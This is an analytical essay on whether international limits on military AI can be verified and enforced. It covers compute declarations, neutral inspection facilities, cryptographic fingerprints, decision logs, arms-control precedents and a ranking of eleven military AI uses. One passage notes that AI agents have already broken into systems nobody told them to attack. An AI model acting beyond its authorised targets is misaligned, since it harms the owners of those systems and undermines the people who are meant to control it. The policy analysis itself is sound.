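Inspectors can verify a limit on AI training with chip counts and meters. To verify a limit on using AI for targeting, they would have to read the requests sent to the AI, which would also reveal war plans. The inspecting state would gain more from using those plans than from keeping the agreement, so the other state would never let its inspectors in.

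Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that even meters could let monitors learn how quickly a state can mobilise its compute and which sites support national security work. An unusual burst of activity might also warn an enemy of an offensive. AI can make these leaks worse, because the analysis that helps a monitor detect a violation also extracts more secrets from the same records. A state also has to consider what a rival might learn from stored data using the AI systems available five years later.

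Coe and Vaynman's argument could fail if technology let a state prove compliance without revealing much else. If a sealed computer could read the requests and report only whether they broke a rule, the inspection in the bottom row of the table might expose secrets worth 1 unit instead of 30. The argument could also fail if spies had already obtained the secrets, because an inspection would then do little further harm.

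The two requirements are not sufficient for an agreement, because both sides must first be open to a deal, as Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out. Daley adds that a state has little reason to accept monitoring if it expects a lead in AI to give it a lasting advantage. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, a summary of Vaynman's 2026 book, describes how domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make agreement possible.

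Politicians also decide how much uncertainty they will accept. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections. Opponents of an AI agreement could similarly keep raising possible ways to cheat and demand more access each time.

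### What might be verifiable within a few years

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing in 2025, but could after five years of serious effort. A crash programme might cover a few important sites in about a year, and a stronger system covering more compute might take one to three years. By contrast, they rate the verifiability of rules on AI weapons as "very limited" in 2025 and only "limited" after the same five years.

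They are optimistic about verifying data centres even under difficult conditions. They assume that developers can split training among many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that military and intelligence services use AI for secret work, which a treaty may cover. They even think a military force could prove its compliance without revealing where its chips are.

Some rules on use are much easier to verify than others. A suitably equipped data centre could prove that it ran only approved models, or that no user exceeded a set amount of compute, but it would have much more trouble proving that nobody used an approved model to choose targets. Harack and colleagues expect rules on deployment to be harder to verify than rules on development. People use models in many places and for many purposes, and the records are more sensitive. A small amount of use may be enough to cause harm,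 and most methods of verifying an answer take much longer than producing it.

For weapons, they consider four kinds of proof:

- **The AI can't fire.** Inspectors could confirm that the software has no connection to the trigger. But a remote computer could send the command to fire in place of a person, at least while the radio link worked.
- **The weapon is too simple to act alone.** Its chip, memory or battery might be too weak for full autonomy. This margin shrinks as software gets more efficient, and Russia and Ukraine already run image recognition on small, cheap computers.
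- **The weapon contains an approved model.** A device could produce a digital fingerprint of its software for inspectors to compare with the approved version. Nobody is known to have built secure enough hardware for this, and it might take several years. One variant would permanently tie a model to a device, which would rule out updates.
- **Its use followed the rules.** The weapon could record what it did for a later review.

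The technical problems may be solvable, but inspection also creates a political problem, because an enemy could use almost any detail of a weapon's design to develop countermeasures. If a drone recognises tanks mainly by the shape of the turret, an inspector who discovers this learns how to hide a tank. Armies at war would also be reluctant to stop updating their weapons, since the enemy keeps changing its jamming and camouflage. Better sensors or more honest inspectors would not remove these obstacles, which are strong reasons for pessimism.

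### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is for states to declare their compute, as under Plan A, so that inspectors can check the declarations against purchase records, electricity supplies and satellite images. Much of this needs no new technology, so it is the most mature of the cooperative remedies. But even a complete and honest declaration would not show whether the chips were doing civilian or military work, and inspectors could miss small undeclared clusters.

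Rivals could use a sealed facility to check secret data without either side seeing it. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre, preferably in a third country, that both sides would build, guard and monitor together. In normal operation, nothing could enter or leave without both sides' consent. Each side might keep the right to wipe the data centre's memory if it suspected an attack. Construction could start almost immediately, but protecting the site against the best intelligence services involves security problems with no publicly known solution. Harack and colleagues call the facility's feasibility a major uncertainty for the whole field. Even a perfect facility could examine only the records that states brought to it.

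Those records would come from a third remedy, which protects secrets by using digital fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing the file changes the code, but the code does not reveal what the file contains. The process would have four steps:

1. As the military data centre works, trusted hardware fingerprints its models, requests and answers.
2. The other state receives only the fingerprints.
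3. It later picks some at random, and the military copies the matching files to the neutral data centre.
4. A program there confirms that the files match their fingerprints, checks them against the rules and reports only the result.

Random checks can catch even rare violations. If one answer in 10,000 breaks the rules and the program examines 1,000 answers a day, it has about a 10% chance of selecting a violation on any given day and a 95% chance within a month. But if the army disguised its requests so well that the program detected only one in ten of the violations it selected, the chance of catching one within a month would fall to about 26%. The program would also miss any work on computers outside the system.

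The hardware needed for verification is only partly ready. Some leading AI chips already have security features that let them prove which program they ran without exposing the data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that these features would withstand every state's attacks. Separate devices could instead fingerprint the traffic between chips. Engineers might develop these devices within months but have not yet proven them at scale. Tamper-proof power meters are simpler but can't show what a chip is calculating. Experts' estimates for hardware-based verification between rival states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". In August 2026, Daley still called it conjecture that monitoring could keep a rival state from learning more than it should.

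A fourth remedy is to secure the logs of human decisions. A drone or command system would record what its sensors showed, what the software recommended, and who approved the attack and when. It would regularly send out digital fingerprints of these entries so that the state could not rewrite them undetected. A neutral examiner could review the full records after the war. Basic logging is possible with existing technology and some changes to how systems handle data. But human examiners would learn military secrets, and automating the judgment of whether a strike was lawful would be extremely difficult.

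A log can more easily prove that a review was inadequate than that it was good. If it shows one officer approving 180 targets in an hour, the officer spent an average of 20 seconds on each. If it shows ten minutes for each, the officer may have studied the evidence or done something else, or a program may have entered the approvals with the officer's password. A log from one drone also doesn't cover another drone that has no logger. Finally, logs are released late to protect secrets, so they can't serve as a warning. If a breakout leaves only a few months to respond, as in Gan's model, records released years later come too late.

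Intelligence collection is the oldest way to check compliance, and states already do it without anyone's consent. Satellites can find large data centres, intercepted messages may reveal orders, and wreckage shows what hardware a drone carried. A spy or defector might report that officers approve everything the software proposes, which no monitoring device could detect. But an intelligence service that finds no violation can't be sure that none occurred. When it does find one, it may have to keep the evidence secret to protect its source.

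*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining six layers of verification: security features in chips, devices that monitor network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start fairly soon, but their value depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are. Someone in a secret targeting unit who talked to foreign inspectors might face prison for treason.

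If each layer independently had a 30% chance of detecting a violation, all six together would have an 88% chance. But the three layers that depend on equipment would all miss a data centre that inspectors didn't know about. The other three together would have at most a 66% chance of detecting it, and less if only a few loyal people were involved. Baker and colleagues also limit their analysis to work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. A headquarters could run a useful targeting model on far fewer chips, so even a complete version of their system might not cover it.

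### Missiles and microbes

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, shows what inspectors can do with objects they can count. The two countries exchanged lists of their missiles, bombers and launchers, each with its own identification number. Each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors could choose one missile and have its nose section opened to count the warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design while still letting inspectors count them.

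This is the physical equivalent of a computer that reports only whether a file broke a rule. It worked because inspectors could count warheads even under covers, and because adding warheads to a whole missile force takes a long time. But an army could put new software on its drones in an afternoon, and counting the drones would not show an inspector which ones wait for approval and which act alone.

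An earlier missile treaty solved a seemingly similar problem, since it banned only one of two Soviet missiles that were indistinguishable from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. AI has no comparable measurement that experts on both sides would accept.

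Good verification methods didn't protect New START from politics. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency process in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. After the suspension, American satellites could still count Russian missile silos, but inspectors could no longer check how many warheads each missile carried. The treaty expired in February 2026.

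The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is a closer match for a limit on military AI use because its rules also depend on purpose. It lets states keep dangerous microbes for peaceful or protective work, but not for weapons. As Daley notes, the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. The convention still has no standing international verification system. Negotiators tried to add one in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls.

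The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme. Western governments got their first detailed inside account only in 1989, when a senior Soviet scientist defected. The case shows how long a state can hide a large programme in laboratories that also have legitimate uses. A change in how a military headquarters uses AI could be even easier to hide, because it would need no new laboratories and far fewer people.

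Harack and colleagues attribute the lack of verification for biological weapons partly to the great powers' belief that secret violations were unlikely to seriously threaten their security. Governments thought these weapons had less military value than chemical or nuclear ones. Some bans have held without inspection, but few commanders think AI has little military value. Governments that believe a rival's secret use of AI could decide a war are much less likely to accept a promise they can't check.

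## Which uses would continue under almost any agreement?

Intelligence analysis, cyber defence and cyber espionage would probably continue under almost any agreement on AI. They are valuable, outsiders rarely see them, and a state that gave them up alone would be at a serious disadvantage. States could most easily agree to keep AI from making the decision to launch nuclear weapons, because hardly anyone wants to leave that decision to a machine. Most other uses fall in between, and the history of arms control gives some idea of which ones states could limit.

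### Why some limits on weapons hold

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) explains the record of arms control with two factors, desirability and feasibility. A limit is desirable if a weapon seems more horrible than useful, for example because it causes needless suffering, kills indiscriminately or makes a crisis more dangerous. It is feasible if the rule is clear, states can obey it in practice and check on each other, and only a few states have to join.

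Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, yet nearly every state has renounced chemical weapons while nine states keep nuclear ones. Lamberth and Scharre attribute this to the unique value of nuclear weapons. But gas has some military value too. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (CNAS, 2022), the longer study from which Lamberth and Scharre adapted their article, notes that even the threat of gas makes enemy soldiers fight in masks, which restrict their sight, breathing and aim. States have sometimes given up a weapon with some military value, but rarely one they thought could decide a war.

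Fear of retaliation also matters. Lamberth and Scharre cite political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. When one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did too. Treaties helped both sides understand what restraint meant, but Morrow found that "unilateral restraint is rare".

The limits on submarines failed because navies couldn't obey them without losing the submarine's main advantage. The rules required a submarine to surface, give a warning and take the crew aboard before sinking a merchant ship. Even a lightly armed merchant ship could threaten a surfaced submarine. Germany tried to comply early in the First World War, then gave up. The major naval powers reaffirmed the rule in the 1930s, but the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

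The limits on bombing cities failed for different reasons. A 1907 rule protected only "undefended" cities, because its drafters did not foresee how poorly air defences would work. Early in the Second World War, Germany bombed Warsaw and Rotterdam but at first did not bomb British cities. Lamberth and Scharre think Hitler feared that Britain would bomb German cities in return. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain then bombed Berlin, and Hitler responded with the Blitz.

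A rule that states can break by accident is fragile even if both sides want to obey it. If each raid has a 0.3% chance of hitting the wrong city, 1,000 raids have a 95% chance of at least one such mistake. Limits on AI agents could fail the same way, because agents have already broken into systems that nobody told them to attack.

The ban on blinding lasers has held since states adopted it in 1995. It forbids lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so its drafters didn't have to predict how powerful lasers would become. Many people found blinding especially cruel, though CNAS admits it isn't obvious why being blinded is worse than being killed. Armies also lost little, because they may still use "dazzlers", which blind an enemy only temporarily. The ban is therefore a poor precedent for limiting an AI tool that has no good substitute.

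### The legal position of espionage

No general treaty bans spying in peacetime. States punish foreign spies under their own laws and expel diplomats who spy, but most also run intelligence services. In war, the Hague rules of 1907 expressly allow armies to gather information about the enemy. A captured spy may lose the protection due to a prisoner of war, but a state does not break the law simply by sending a spy.

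Scholars disagree about whether the lack of a peacetime rule on spying makes it lawful. Some argue that it does, because states may do whatever international law does not forbid. Others think that a secret operation on another state's territory violates its sovereignty. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an expert guide to the law of cyber operations, takes the middle position that cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself but the method may be. For example, copying a ministry's emails might be lawful, but disabling its servers to get them probably would not be.

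More specific rules protect some targets. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations makes embassies and their archives inviolable. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ordered Australia not to interfere with communications between Timor-Leste and its lawyers, after Australian agents had seized documents from one of the lawyers. Timor-Leste dropped the case the next year, so the court never gave a final ruling.

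None of these rules depends on whether a person or a machine does the spying. If an analyst may lawfully read an intercepted message, no special rule stops a language model from reading it. An agreement against AI espionage would therefore need to ban a method while leaving its purpose lawful. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi limited a purpose instead, agreeing that their governments would not steal trade secrets by cyber means for commercial gain. The agreement did not cover spying for national security, and American officials later accused China of breaking even this narrow promise.

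Some arms control treaties have protected spying used to check compliance. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the SALT I agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to check compliance by their own means, such as satellites, and promised not to interfere with this monitoring or deliberately hide things from it. The protection did not extend to other espionage.

An AI agreement would probably need to protect intelligence gathering in a similar way, because intelligence services are among the few organisations that could find an undeclared data centre. Their analysts would want AI to search satellite images, so a limit on AI could increase intelligence services' demand for it. Protecting cyber espionage would be much harder, because an agent that enters a data centre's network to see which models run there could also damage them.

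### A ranking of eleven uses

The table rates each use from 1 to 3 on four factors. A higher number means that the use is harder to stop.

- **Value:** how much military advantage it offers
- **Hidden:** how little of it outsiders can see
- **Cost:** how much a state loses by abstaining alone
- **Overlap:** how closely it resembles civilian work

The ratings and the order are the author's inference, not published findings. They predict which uses would continue under an agreement, not how widely armed forces use AI today.

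| Use | Value | Hidden | Cost | Overlap | Total | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | **12** | The same models summarise news and intercepts |
| Cyber defence | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | **12** | Hospitals and banks need it too |
| Cyber espionage | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | **11** | The victim may never notice |
| Weapons research | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | **10** | Universities use similar tools, though weapons tests may be visible |
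| Target nomination | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | **10** | A strike looks the same whoever proposed it |
| Logistics | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | **10** | Delivery companies run similar software |
| Missile defence | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | **9** | People may be too slow to respond |
| Terminal guidance | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | **9** | Wreckage can reveal the chip, and fibre-optic cables are an alternative |
| Planning | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | **9** | Only a war shows whether the plans are better |
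| Autonomous attacks on people | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | **8** | An operator can often approve the target instead |
| Nuclear launch decisions | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | **6** | Very little benefit and an enormous risk |

How much a state loses by abstaining depends on what a rival could do with the advantage. If a state stops using AI to find flaws in its own software, its rival's AI may find them first. If it stops using AI for logistics, its supplies will probably arrive later and cost more, but it has people who can do the work. A warship's crew may be unable to do the AI's work themselves when several missiles are seconds away.

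States may overestimate what they would lose by abstaining. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) argues that armed forces may cut short their testing if they believe rivals are doing the same. It gives the example of Germany, which diverted money from proven weapons to jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters during the Second World War. None of these matured until after the war. A government that abstained from an unreliable AI system might also lose nothing, but it could not know this beforehand.

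The totals weight all four factors equally, although CNAS considers military value the most important influence on whether states want a limit. Doubling the weight of military value changes the order in the middle of the table but leaves the top three and bottom two in place, so a one-point difference in the middle means very little.

The table also leaves out how horrible a use seems. Missile defence would probably last longer than expected from its total, because few people object to a machine that shoots down missiles. Target nomination is more likely to anger the public because mistakes kill people. But an agreement would probably require a person to approve each strike, so AI could still propose targets.

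### Limits that work without inspection

Some limits can work despite secrecy. CNAS lists several agreements that have no formal verification system, including the 1899 ban on expanding bullets and the 1925 ban on using gas in war. The United States and the Soviet Union also showed restraint over neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons without a formal agreement. Lamberth and Scharre find that an agreement's legal status seems to have little effect on whether it succeeds. A government that refuses every limit it can't verify might therefore reject some that would work.

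Stigma can discourage the use of even an effective weapon. The modern bans on chemical and biological weapons built on ancient prohibitions against poison. An AI weapon that hunts people could acquire a similar reputation, especially if photographs of its victims spread. Software that translates intercepted messages would probably not provoke the same reaction. People may object strongly to mass surveillance, but the people being watched rarely know whether AI was involved.

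A lack of military interest can be enough by itself to produce restraint. States found it easy to ban military bases on the moon because they had little use for them. Commanders may also see little value in a weapon that they can't recall or predict, because it might attack their own troops. This is a reason to expect some restraint even without a treaty, but that reason would weaken as the weapons became more reliable.

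Fear of retaliation deters violations only if the victim can detect them and respond. Nazi Germany murdered people with gas in the death camps but did not use it against powers that could retaliate with gas. During Syria's civil war, Bashar al-Assad used gas against his own people, who had no gas to use in return.

No one can tell from a bomb crater whether software chose the target, so retaliation is better suited to protecting a particular target, such as a hospital or a nuclear command system, than to enforcing a ban on using AI to plan attacks. The case for limits without inspection is strong for the last two rows of the table and weak for the first three, where the uses are valuable, carry little stigma, and are often unknown to the victim.

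### The best prospects for restraint

Human control of nuclear launch meets most of Lamberth and Scharre's conditions. Delegating the launch decision to AI has little military value, the basic rule is simple, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. No state is known to depend on AI for the decision, and Lamberth and Scharre note that something can be easier to ban before armed forces rely on it. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that states may have more room to cooperate on AI in the nuclear domain than on other AI or nuclear issues. But cooperation on nuclear weapons in general is going badly. For example, the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document.

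Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the wider principle of human control over AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the more general Chinese account, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control".

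TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Even Bessent's version of the understanding would allow a president to approve a war and leave AI to nominate every target in it. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the two governments' September arrangements for dialogue also lacked verification and enforcement.

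The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes more precise proposals from two participants in a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants to forbid AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems on its own. He also wants both countries to define "meaningful human control", so that they can't use the same phrase for very different degrees of delegation. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argues that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure.

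The rule on cyberattacks may be more useful than the rule on launch, because states are much more tempted to use AI agents in cyber operations. It is also easier to break by accident, so each state would need technical barriers that kept its agents out of the forbidden networks, and a way to explain a mistake quickly. Jiang proposes a military hotline for such explanations.

Limits on autonomous weapons that attack people are the next best prospect. A ban could leave armies with drones whose operators approve each human target, just as the ban on blinding lasers left them with dazzlers. These drones work less well when jamming cuts the radio link, but target lock and fibre-optic cables reduce the problem. Major powers also have a selfish reason to act. A News reports that the UN human rights office warned that weapons of this kind could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals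 unless states prohibit them. A treaty could reduce the supply of finished weapons, though it would not stop a gang from modifying a commercial drone.

A ban on targeting people would be difficult to define, because a drone that attacks a truck also attacks the driver. The 1997 mine treaty dealt with a similar problem by banning mines that a person sets off but not those designed for vehicles. A treaty on drones could likewise forbid software that selects people as targets but allow software that selects tanks or radars. The talks in Geneva could adopt this distinction.

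Inspectors would still struggle to tell permitted software from forbidden software. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states could instead ban all small armed drones, whether or not they use AI. Cold War treaties did something similar when they banned whole classes of missile rather than only those with nuclear warheads. Such a drone ban would be far easier to check, but Russia and Ukraine depend on small drones, so they would almost certainly refuse it.

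Rules on visible behaviour avoid some of this difficulty. Lamberth and Scharre propose an agreement on autonomous ships and aircraft, modelled on the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. The new agreement could require an armed autonomous ship to keep its distance from other vessels and give a clear signal before using force. Nearby crews could see whether the ship complied, and neither navy would have to reveal its software.

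### What would change the order

Nuclear launch would move up the table if states lost confidence that their weapons could survive a first strike, because an automatic launch system could start to look like a useful deterrent. States would then find it much harder to keep their promise of human control.

A disaster clearly caused by AI could make a limit more desirable. People did not fully appreciate the horror of gas or nuclear weapons until armies used them. But the strike on the school at Minab has not led to a ban on AI target nomination. Old data and human error contributed to the strike, which makes it easier for governments to treat it as a failure of procedure. The case for a ban would be stronger if an autonomous weapon killed a crowd without human approval.

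The use of AI in planning and logistics could become harder to limit as armed forces come to rely on it. A headquarters that still has experienced planners can go back to working without AI, but one that has cut those posts would have to recruit and train people before it could safely comply with a ban.

Better verification could make target nomination and terminal guidance less likely to continue under an agreement. Lamberth and Scharre warn, however, that if devices continuously monitored weapons' software, an alert about even a permitted update just before a war could convince a rival that the state making it was cheating.
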